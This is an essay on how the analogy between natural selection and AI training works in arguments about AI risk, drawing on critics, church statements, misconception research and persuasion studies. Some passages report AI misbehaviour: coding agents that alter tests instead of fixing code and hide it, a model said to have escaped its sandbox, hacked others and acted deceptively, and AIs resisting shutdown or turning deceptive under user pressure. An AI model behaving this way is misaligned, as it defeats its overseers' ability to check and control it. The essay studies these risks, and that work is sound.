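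Dixon's objections were about machines. In *Fearing the Terminator: Does Current Tech Warrant the Doomsaying?*, he argued that AI is gathered rather than grown. Training extracts correlations from human text, and it works on tokens, which are fragments a few characters long. A program might split "therapist" into "thera" and "pist", neither of which means anything. He argued that a system built from such pieces can place dogs near cats without knowing anything about either, and that there can be no mind without meaning. This is a weak argument, since individual letters mean nothing either, and people write meaningful books with them. Dixon did agree with Yudkowsky that engineers can't trace which of a model's numbers produced a particular answer, which is a large part of what Yudkowsky means by "grown".

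In *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?*, Dixon argued that desires and goals require a sense of self, so that there is something it is like to have them. He described Yudkowsky and Soares as materialists, who think everything about the mind comes from matter, and argued that machines would have no minds even if materialism were true. If the mind is a by-product of the brain, he said, it must depend on the brain's physical make-up, because people are conscious before they have learned anything. A computer has no neurons or chemical messengers. If consciousness is instead present in all matter, he saw no reason to think that a computer's electrons are arranged in the right way to form a mind. He said people see minds in chatbots for the same reason that, in 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be alone with ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist.

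A defender of the AI argument can accept nearly all of this. A chess program has no inner life, but it steers towards checkmate and blocks moves that would prevent it. Misalignment requires only a system that reliably steers towards something its makers did not intend. Writers who say that an AI "wants" things invite Dixon's reply, and that word may put off a reader like him more than "evolved" does.

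Dixon's series counts against the simplest prediction, that people who doubt evolution will reject the conclusion about AI because they reject the premise. He was writing for an outlet whose publisher campaigns against the standard account of evolution, and its readers would probably have welcomed an attack on that account, but he rejected the conclusion for other reasons. He ended the third article by agreeing that AI poses a serious risk, which he expected to come from people abusing it.

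This is only one case, and Dixon may not have doubted evolution at all. Supporters of intelligent design differ over how much of it they accept, and he did not give his own view. A reviewer can also leave a premise unchallenged without believing it. The example he repeated was about how unpredictable evolution is. He did not mention sucralose or contraception, so it is unclear from the articles how he would have responded to the claim that people stopped pursuing what selection favoured.

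His series also suggests possible reasons for distrusting the authors that would have remained even if they had left evolution out of the argument. The opening article mentions that Yudkowsky did not finish high school, that the investor Peter Thiel funded his institute, and that his intellectual circle overlaps with a movement once promoted by Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for fraud. Dixon grouped the book with other odd ideas from Silicon Valley.

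### How churches describe the dangers of AI

Religious bodies have issued their own warnings about AI, and these do not depend on any account of human origins. In January 2025 the Vatican published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. It holds that only human beings can be morally responsible, so the people who design and use a system must answer for what it does. The note bases human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image, so a person's worth does not depend on skills that a machine might match.

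The Vatican also warned that people who turn to AI for companionship or meaning may fall into idolatry, treating something humans have made as greater than themselves. AI may be more seductive than a statue because it can talk, or seem to. In its discussion of war, the note applies the term "existential risk" to autonomous weapons that could threaten whole regions or humanity itself. In May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

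Southern Baptists use many of the same ideas, even though their best-known seminary president rejects evolution outright. In 2019 the denomination's public policy arm published a statement of principles signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signatories said people should never use technology to usurp the dominion over creation that God gave to humanity, or assign moral agency to technology. In June 2023 the Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution calling for human dignity to be central to any rules on AI. The convention attributed the dangers of powerful inventions to the Fall, the Christian teaching that human sin has damaged everything in creation. It asked members to avoid both uncritical enthusiasm and fearful rejection.

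These warnings overlap only partly with concerns about misalignment. Idolatry would be a danger even if every AI system did exactly what its makers intended, because the harm comes from how people treat the machine. Obedient systems could also threaten dignity and work. The distinction between creature and creator is more relevant to misalignment because it implies that people should keep authority over what they make. A Southern Baptist who accepts the 2019 statement therefore already has a reason to object to an AI that its makers cannot control. But the same person has also been taught that machines have no moral agency, and may stop listening, as Dixon did, at the claim that an AI could have goals of its own.

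## How people who accept evolution misread the analogy

Gallup and the Pew Research Center ask people whether humans evolved, but not how evolution works. A speaker may face an audience where everyone accepts evolution but few could explain it. Those listeners won't reject the analogy's first premise, but they may misunderstand it.

### What people think natural selection does

Shtulman (2006), in *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, tested 42 high school and college students, all but two of whom agreed that species have changed over time. The 30 questions were meant to distinguish two ideas of how species change. In Darwin's theory, individuals differ by chance, and selection shifts the mix of traits. Many of Darwin's predecessors thought instead that a species has an essence that changes to meet the species' needs, so all its members change together.

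In one task, participants shaded rows of peppered moths to show what a collector would have found every 25 years as soot darkened the English countryside. Only 22% drew anything like the gradual spread of dark moths that Darwin's theory predicts, while 47% drew all the moths darkening together. Another question asked which explanation for a youth basketball team's improvement was most like Darwin's theory. The right answer, chosen by 49%, was that more players had tried out for the same number of places. The others thought the players had grown taller, practised harder or gained experience. The participants included three biologists who took the test as a check on the questions, so the students alone did slightly worse.

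Overall, eight students reasoned mainly as Darwin did, 19 relied on the idea of a changing essence, and 15 mixed the two. Twelve of the 19 still endorsed natural selection as the best explanation of how species adapt. The sample was small and young, but larger studies have also found poor understanding. *Understanding Natural Selection* (Gregory, 2009) reviewed dozens of them and concluded that it is not unusual for fewer than 10% of those tested to have a working grasp of the process. Among 182 first-year biology students in the north-eastern United States, 3% had an adequate understanding before their course. Among 380 visitors to six American museums, who probably knew more than most adults, 30% explained change by natural selection. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different tests and standards.

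The most common error is to think that organisms change because they need to. *Diagnostic of students' misconceptions using the Biological Concepts Instrument (BCI)* reports that, when asked where differences in body size among lizards came from, 33.7% of students correctly chose random genetic change and recombination. Wrong answers included the idea that the lizards had to change to survive. *STEM and Non-STEM Misconceptions About Evolution* reports that only 5.4% of 547 undergraduates rejected the statement that evolution involves "individuals changing in order to adapt to their environment". That figure probably overstates the problem, because the statement sounds like an ordinary summary of evolution and the students did reasonably well on about nine of the other questions.

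Psychologists trace the error to a habit that begins in childhood. Kelemen found that young children explain pointy rocks by saying that the points stop animals from sitting on them. Kelemen and Rosset called this habit the "human function compunction" and found that people in higher education still accept statements such as "finches diversified in order to survive". Gregory reports that some researchers think science lessons suppress the habit without replacing it.

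A listener who thinks species change to get what they need may accept the analogy but miss its point. They could see falling birth rates as one more adaptation, perhaps to a crowded planet, and contraception as evolution working well. This is a guess, since Shtulman did not ask about contraception, but Gregory lists the belief that organisms act for the long-term good of their species among the common errors.

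### Why listeners take more from an analogy than the speaker meant

Even a listener who understands natural selection has to work out which parts of it apply to AI. In *Structure‐Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner gave an influential account of how people do this, in which they carry over the relations between things but not the properties of the things themselves. A pupil told that electric current is like flowing water should conclude that a battery drives current as a pump drives water, not that electricity is wet.

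According to Gentner's (2025) encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, the listener first pairs each part of the familiar case with one part of the new case. The listener then uses what else is true of the familiar case to make guesses about the new one, which Gentner calls candidate inferences. The listener should drop any guess that contradicts what is already known about the new case.

The evolution analogy should carry over only a short chain of causes, from selection to proxy goals that outlast their usefulness. But people prefer to carry over whole systems of connected causes, and evolution is a well-known example, in which mutation and a struggle to survive decide who has offspring. A machine-learning researcher will discard the parts that don't fit, but most listeners know too little about AI training to do so.

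Errors of this kind can last. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (*Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, 1988) interviewed medical students who had learned about blood flow by comparing it to household plumbing. In rigid pipes under steady pressure, resistance depends mainly on the pipe's width. But blood vessels stretch and the heart pumps in beats, so blood also has to overcome other kinds of opposition. The students had usually been taught this, yet many ignored the other kinds or treated them as forms of resistance, reasoning that stretchiness matters only because it changes a vessel's width.

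None of these students thought that blood vessels were rigid, but they still held conclusions that depended on rigidity. Similarly, a listener who knows that chatbots don't reproduce may still expect an AI to act like something descended from a long line of survivors. Spiro and colleagues found such errors even when teachers and textbooks had stressed an analogy's limits. They advised teachers to point out where each analogy misleads and to add others that correct it.

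Their evidence consists of examples from students who needed to master a subject, without counts of how many made each mistake. They did not object to using one analogy to introduce an idea. Gray and Holyoak (2021) also defend comparing a cell to a restaurant kitchen, although kitchens don't reproduce by splitting in two, as long as the instructor recognises the flaws. An audience at a talk on AI needs only an introduction. The analogy becomes a problem when listeners go on to judge policies with evolution as their only model, because evolution has no counterpart to an engineer who tests a system and retrains it.

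A speaker can anticipate the most likely misreadings and add a sentence to prevent each one. Warnings failed with some of the medical students, so the speaker should also check whether listeners understand the added sentences.

### "Evolution wanted something, and we disobeyed"

Phrases such as "evolution's goal" make this reading more likely, and so does pairing genetic fitness with a training objective that somebody chose. Gregory warns that even standard terms such as "favoured" and "selected for" can suggest a conscious chooser to people outside biology. Darwin admitted in 1868 that "natural selection" was in some respects a bad term for this reason. He expected readers to get used to it, but Gregory thinks that takes more than a little familiarity.

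People who take the Pill are not defying anyone, but this reading turns the analogy into a story about rebellion. Listeners will picture an AI that resents its orders, and may suppose that firmer orders would solve the problem.

Speakers can say what a trait is for. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education*, argues that explanations by natural selection properly refer to what a trait does, since a useful trait spreads because of its effects. He thinks the problem is the "design stance", an intuition that nature is designed. This intuition seems to be independent of religious belief, at least in the young, so a secular audience may be just as prone to it as a religious one.

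The human case can be explained without implying that evolution gave us an order: "Ancestors who liked sugar left more children, so we like sugar too, even when it no longer does us any good." The AI case needs a different explanation because a company does have intentions: "The company knows what it wants, but training can reward only what the AI does."

### "AI systems are bred by mutation and survival"

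Comparing gradient descent to natural selection makes it easy to imagine a population of AIs in which the unfit die out. Even Robert Wright, a journalist who has written several books on evolution, describes training in nearly these terms. He published *The God Test* in 2026, partly because he was dissatisfied with how Yudkowsky had been warning people about AI. A review by the blogger Finite Ape, also titled *The God Test*, quotes Wright's description of training as "prediction, mutation, prediction, mutation". Wright also writes that training preserves mutations that improve a model's use of language.

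The blogger objected that natural selection can only choose among variants that already exist, whereas gradient descent moves each weight in a calculated direction. If training worked by selection, developers would have to make randomly varied copies of a language model and wait for one that happened to predict words slightly better. Wright's version is closer to the old idea that a giraffe's neck grew because the giraffe was trying to reach higher branches.

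The mistaken belief that organisms change in the direction they need to describes a process that works more like gradient descent than Darwinian evolution does. This misunderstanding may make the analogy more convincing to a listener who holds it than to a biologist.

The mutation story also makes AI seem less designed than it is. The blogger complained that Wright gives training too much credit and the models' designers too little, which makes AI look "more mysterious, and more frightening, than it is". A listener who believes the story and later learns how training works has good reason to doubt the speaker's other claims.

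One sentence is enough to correct this misreading: "Developers take one network and adjust all its numbers a little at a time, rather than breeding a crowd of AIs and keeping the survivors." Developers also compare finished models and drop the worse ones, but the analogy isn't about that process.

### "AI systems will want to reproduce or dominate"

The analogy depends on humans' indifference to spreading their genes, so a listener who concludes that AIs will want offspring has it backwards. A listener could make this mistake because people associate natural selection with selfishness and much of the analogy is about reproduction.

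Experts also connect selection with selfish machines. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, quotes the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that, if developers program advanced AIs badly, natural selection will favour those that put their own survival first. It also cites optimists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expect AIs to have no urge to dominate because they did not evolve. A talk that dwells on evolution could give listeners either idea.

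Hendrycks argued that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich replied that he changes what he means by "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, but dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or kept them from mating, and this ruthless selection made dogs meek. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decide which AI systems to build and release, and GPT-4 did not produce its successor by competing in the wild.

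The two philosophers don't claim that domestication makes AI safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could want lethal AI. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that escaped human control and copied themselves would be very dangerous.

Wright has a different worry about the breeders, according to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2026). He argues that companies train AIs to have the traits users like, and users don't select for honesty. People sometimes want a friend or a therapist to shade the truth, so they will encourage deceptive AIs without meaning to. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where competition has made flying safer because passengers and regulators insisted on it. But this comparison doesn't answer Wright's worry, because passengers notice when planes crash, while users can't penalise a deception they never discover.

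All of this concerns which AI systems prosper in a market. Boudry and Friederich set aside the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to protect itself and gather resources. People who use the evolution analogy often rely on that argument too, so they shouldn't correct the misreading by promising that AIs won't seek power. They could say, "This doesn't mean an AI will want offspring or power for its own sake, but it may resist being switched off because it can't finish a job once it is off."

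### "Humans turned out well, so AI will too"

The analogy presents its own audience as an example of something going wrong, but people who have planned their families and enjoyed diet drinks may reasonably feel that it went right. Cannell's argument that the large human population shows selection succeeded is a technical version of this response, but listeners can reach the same conclusion simply because they like their lives.

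Structure-mapping helps explain why this is so tempting. Gentner notes that people find an analogy harder to follow when similar things play different parts in its two halves. Here humans are the product of the process in the first half and run it in the second. The AI in the second half corresponds to the humans in the first, but listeners will naturally keep identifying with the humans.

Wright's earlier work could add to the confusion. As Scialabba (2026) explains in a review of *The God Test*, Wright argued in *Nonzero* (1999) that evolution makes organisms and societies more complex, and that complexity favours cooperation. Someone who remembers only this argument might expect AI to continue the trend. Wright doesn't, and warns that the outcome could be catastrophic. None of his reviewers draws that optimistic conclusion either, so this misreading is a prediction based on how people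 process analogies, and little published evidence supports it yet.

A speaker can prevent this misreading by telling listeners, "Birth control benefits the people who use it, but in the AI case the AI is in their position, and we are the ones who may not get what we were counting on."

### "AI is the next stage of evolution, so nobody should resist it"

A talk that moves from apes to humans to AI resembles the familiar picture of evolution as a march of progress, and the audience may conclude that AI is the next step. That idea is almost as old as Darwin's theory. Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "real supremacy over the world". They attribute many such predictions to the outdated belief that natural selection drives life towards perfection.

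Wright's *The God Test* is the most prominent recent version. On NetGalley, its publisher calls AI "an evolutionary force that will alter the trajectory of humanity itself". Wright borrows from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Catholic priest and palaeontologist who thought life was converging on a single planetary mind. Wright thinks it was very likely from the start that life would produce something like a global brain, though he denies that any mysterious force pushed it along.

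He wants governments to slow AI down and regulate it together. Listeners would therefore have to make the step from "AI comes next" to "nobody should resist it" themselves, and it is a bad step, because something can be likely or natural and still be worth preventing.

Even without that step, a speaker who tells the story can lose the listeners who know evolution best. The New Republic's reviewer shared Wright's hopes for global government but called his account of evolution "mostly hokum", noting that bacteria and crabs are still here, many simple creatures evolved recently, and many complex ones died out. The reviewer then rejected the idea that AI is a new kind of being, calling it a tool. The blogger at Finite Ape, who had read Wright for fifteen years, also disputed the claim that evolution has a direction, and the book left them no more convinced of the need to slow AI down. Both had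 other objections, so their reviews don't prove that the evolutionary story put them off.

The natural selection analogy doesn't depend on evolution having a direction or a next stage, and a speaker can say so: "Evolution isn't heading anywhere, and nothing in our past obliges anyone to build these machines."

### Two reviewers who understood the argument

Some listeners will understand the analogy and use it against the speaker. The journalist Timothy B. Lee did this in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* published in Understanding AI. He agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that developers won't be able to make AI models reliably follow instructions or human values. He also liked the lesson they drew from the peacock's tail, that some details can't be predicted "no matter how clever you are".

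Lee then applied the same principle to the AI. The book suggests that a superintelligent AI might need less than a week to master DNA well enough to design new forms of life. But if living things are too complex for anyone to predict, however clever, the AI can't predict them either. It would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. Lee concluded that AI would gain far less power than the book claims.

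His objection is partly right. Predicting what an unguided process will produce is harder than making something on purpose, and a breeder who could never have foreseen the peacock can still breed birds with longer tails. But the breeder needs many generations of trial and error, which is the kind of delay Lee had in mind. The original claim invited the objection by being stronger than it needed to be. "Nobody watching the peacock's ancestors would have guessed that tail" makes the point about training without claiming a limit on what any possible intelligence could predict.

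Clara Collier takes the danger of superintelligent AI seriously, but she was harder on the book. In her September 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, she complained that it was full of examples that "don't quite make sense". She did not discuss the comparison with human evolution, but one of her more specific objections affects it. The book argues that AIs will have strange goals because developers grow them instead of designing them by hand. Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had already predicted strange goals in 2006, for a different reason, when he expected programmers to design AI by hand.

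A reader who knows this history may suspect that the evolution analogy is only rhetorical, and that the people who use it would hold the same conclusion without it. Yudkowsky could answer that two separate reasons support the same conclusion.

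## Experiments on which AI risk arguments change minds

Lee and Collier each read a whole book about AI risk before judging it, but most people a speaker hopes to persuade will hear one argument once. Several researchers have measured how a short text or talk affects people's views, usually by asking for those views before and after. No known experiment isolates the evolution analogy, for example by giving half the readers a text with the analogy and the other half the same text without it. Estimates of its effect therefore have to rely on tests of other arguments, one talk that used the analogy along with much else, and research on metaphors in general.

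### Eleven short texts

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of the American public that the research group ran in 2024. About 570 people took part, 500 of them in the largest poll. Each person first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if developed, would cause humanity to go extinct or be substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

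Ten of the texts were real arguments. The eleventh was a control arguing only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity.

In the largest poll, 65% of people kept the same probability estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate among readers of the real arguments rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Initial estimates were fairly high, with an average of 24% and a median of 11%.

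Of the 500 people, about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, which is weak evidence that the texts had any effect. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap at least that large would still appear about 6 times in 100. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice.

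AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* presents the arguments. The table groups them by how much they raised people's estimates of the risk.

| Text | Claim in brief | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | People given far more power may choose futures that others would find catastrophic | Among the largest rises |
| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and make them easier to get | Among the largest rises |
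| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to steer them | Among the largest rises |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI would dominate humans in the same way | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals incompatible with human welfare | Middle |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI because it makes them better | Middle |
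| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how trained systems work inside | Near the bottom |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that harms everyone | Near the bottom |
| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Near the bottom |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute substantially to music production | Third from the bottom |
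| Expert opinion | Experts give a substantial chance of extinction or disempowerment | Bottom |

None of the ten real arguments uses the evolution analogy, but two of them make part of the same case. One premise of "Competent non-aligned agents" is that people won't work out how to give AI systems suitable goals, which the analogy is meant to support. "Powerful black boxes" describes training as repeatedly modifying a random system until it behaves as desired, without anyone understanding the result. That is close to the analogy's premise about gradient descent, and the argument did badly. The three most effective arguments were about people misusing power, dangerous inventions and the pace of change, none of which requires an AI to have goals of its own.

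The exact order of the arguments doesn't mean much, because 500 people were split across eleven texts and only about 45 read each one. At the average rates, nine of those 45 would raise their estimate and seven would lower it, a difference of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 17. Replacing a few readers could have moved an argument from the middle of the table to the top.

The control text, which was about music, gives a stronger reason for caution than the arithmetic does. Readers rated it the third most compelling of the eleven texts, though only two texts did worse at raising estimates. The average rating for every text was between 2 and 3 out of 5. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Asking people how convincing they found an argument is therefore a poor way to measure whether it changed their minds.

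A reader of the report suggested a simple possible explanation for why the expert opinion argument failed. According to the argument, experts commonly put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at figures such as 0.4% to 5%. The median participant had already answered 11%, so learning what experts thought was a good reason to lower that estimate. The same text might have raised the estimates of people who started at 1%.

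In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 80 tries. Many of those who lowered their estimate had said they found the argument fairly compelling. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

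AI Impacts compared successive polls and did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed to the reversal. Still, the reversal is a warning to anyone using the evolution analogy, since its counterarguments are easy to find and some are good. A text that does well when tested alone may do badly in a newspaper that prints a reply beside it. Another reader proposed adding an answer to each counterargument to see whether that would restore the original effect.

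### An evening at Harvard

A talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 came close to trying this, because he could answer each objection as it came up. He spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

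*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers 89 of the event's roughly 180 attendees, who completed surveys both before and after it. In the main question, people chose one of seven ranges to estimate how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

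| How much they had heard about the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One further person had heard nothing about it. The pattern makes sense if people respond mainly to arguments that are new to them. Someone who has read a lot about AI risk has probably already seen the contraception example and taken it into account. The two experts who moved down are too few to show that the event tended to reassure experts. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the objections.

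All the groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers left more worried than the experts. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the audience as a whole. However, an hour with a skilled advocate can make people more certain without making them more accurate, and the people who knew most about the subject did not change their views in the same way.

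The event is especially relevant because Soares used the evolution analogy. According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, he gave birth control as an example of people satisfying a drive while avoiding the result it once led to. He said, "We are programmed with drives for reproduction," which may lead listeners to imagine a programmer. He also asked the audience to imagine mad scientists breeding highly intelligent "razor crabs" and putting them in charge of factories and weapons. He described coding agents that change a test instead of fixing the code, then apologise and sometimes do it again while hiding it better. He also discussed the allegation that ChatGPT had driven a teenager to suicide.

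Any of these could have changed people's minds, as could the discussion or simply spending an evening thinking about the question. The result shows that a talk can contain the analogy and still persuade newcomers, but it is impossible to tell from one event whether the analogy helped or hindered.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge several other limits. People chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they arrived far more worried than most experts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. No comparison group heard a different talk. People may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll, and the speaker was a co-author of the study.

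Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If listeners who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the average rise is too high. Had none of those 40 changed their minds, it would have been

(89 × 6.4) / 129 ≈ 4.4

percentage points instead of 6.4.

The Harvard result is also a poor guide to how a church group or a random sample of voters would respond, because the audience probably included few people who think that humans were created in their present form. The survey had no questions about evolution or religion, but the talk was about science and took place near Harvard. Of the 89 people, 23 worked in scientific fields outside universities, and 25 were students, faculty or university staff.

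### Machine-learning experts

Experts are harder to persuade, and the only one of these experiments that tested them was too small to establish which argument they prefer. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and surveyed 111 who had graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Each participant rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

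One passage, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, summarised the worry that AI systems may not share human goals. Another came from an essay by the technologist Bill Joy, mostly about the dangers of technologies other than AI. A third, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, told a vivid story set in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED news article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as the control because it did not mention human-level AI or extinction.

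Concern rose slightly after the readings, but Field found no statistically significant change and no significant difference between the passages. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have detected only a very large difference. Readers rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but as the music text in the AI Impacts polls showed, a text can be rated highly without changing beliefs.

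The answers given before the readings are more informative. At that point, 37% agreed that future AIs "will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The evolution analogy targets the first belief, but it assumes that AI systems could have goals. Many people in an expert audience may not yet accept that assumption, and they would have little interest in evidence that selection gave humans the wrong goals.

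Field also found that many experts knew little about the literature on AI safety. Only 21% said they had good or fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the argument about why AI systems might seek power. People who knew it well were less likely to regard future AIs as mere tools, by 29% to 41%. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with this research.

Worrying about AI could also lead people to learn the term, because those who already worry have more reason to read about AI. Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from a single fellowship programme on AI safety, which they had presumably joined because they were worried. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

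The experts' objections to the passages resemble complaints about the analogy in online debates. One reader found "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another complained about drawing conclusions by extending a line on a graph. Field also cites 2022 interviews in which Vael Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by other machine-learning researchers. This suggests, but does not prove, that a comparison with human ancestors would start at a disadvantage with this audience.

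### Testing messages on the public

Explaining why AI might develop unintended goals helps only if listeners doubt that it could. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined objections to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation. The statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed.

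Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Only 9% said that people would keep AI under control, for instance because it can do only what someone programs it to do. That is the objection the evolution analogy answers. About 31% of the sample disagreed with the statement, so the people who raised this objection were

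0.31 × 0.09 ≈ 0.03

or about 3 in every 100 people surveyed. People do not always know their real reasons, and some who said "not extinction" may have been assuming that AI would stay under control. But a speaker who spends ten minutes on how training can go wrong will leave the most common objection untouched.

Research on priorities has produced similar results. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would most motivate them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to a politician. There were 18 messages, three each about children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.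 Existential risk was last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this partly by people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty relating to events nobody has experienced, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of either for AI. Their method also forces some message to rank last, even if all of them would make people more concerned. And a message about extinction differs from an explanation of why AI might cause it, so the ranking provides little evidence about the analogy itself.

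Neuroscience News describes three experiments with 10,800 participants by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi. People read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms, but the headlines about catastrophe still raised concern about catastrophic risks and didn't reduce concern about present harms.

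Researchers get much larger effects when they ask people whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Noah C. Wilson had people read educational material about catastrophic AI risks for an average of three minutes. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. When AI Impacts asked for a probability before and after its texts, only 20% of respondents gave a higher probability afterwards. The materials and samples differed, but part of the gap probably comes from politeness, since people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher would like.

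The most recent tests compared two ways of convincing people that AI could cause a catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a script. In the first round, they heard that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

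For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. In August, future dangers seemed plausible that people had dismissed as conjecture in July.

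The comparison is suggestive at best, because Engagious doesn't report the number of participants and changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, the new version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. But the executives' warnings did poorly among conservatives, which is consistent with the AI Impacts polls, where expert opinion came last. Speakers often introduce AI risk by listing the famous people who worry about it, and neither test supports doing this for a general audience.

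Participants were just as sceptical of promises. When Engagious played them a script in favour of rapid AI development, they did not believe many of its claims about longer lives, abundant food and economic growth. They seem to have distrusted confident predictions about the future, whichever side made them. The evolution analogy refers to things that have already happened, such as the invention of contraception, but they happened to humans. A speaker who uses it must therefore also argue that AI is a similar case, which is unnecessary when citing an incident involving an AI.

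In the first round, participants supported all six measures that Engagious described, including government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who only wants support for such measures may therefore not need to explain misalignment.

### Metaphors in persuasion research

Many experiments have compared a metaphor with the same message in literal language. Meta-analyses that pool these experiments find that metaphor is slightly more persuasive on average. Sopory and Dillard's *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (2002) found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor and attitude change. A later meta-analysis of studies published between 2001 and 2015 found a correlation of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.12).

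Suppose that 100 people read a literal message, another 100 read a version with a metaphor, and half of all 200 are persuaded. A correlation of 0.07 then means that the literal message persuaded about 46 or 47 people and the version with a metaphor persuaded 53 or 54, a gain of seven.

Sopory and Dillard found a much larger correlation, 0.42, under the best conditions. The message used a single metaphor early and did not extend it, and the metaphor was new to the audience but its subject was familiar. By the same conversion, that would mean 71 readers persuaded with the metaphor and 29 without it. Few experiments are likely to have met all these conditions, so this figure is less trustworthy than the average.

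The evolution analogy meets some of the conditions, since it is new to many people and a speaker can put it at the start. But it explains AI training, which most audiences know little about. Writers also tend to extend the analogy from sugar to sucralose, contraception and peacocks, and each addition gives listeners another chance to carry over the wrong part, as the research on structure-mapping would predict. On this evidence, one sentence about sugar early in a talk would probably persuade more people than a chapter on the analogy.

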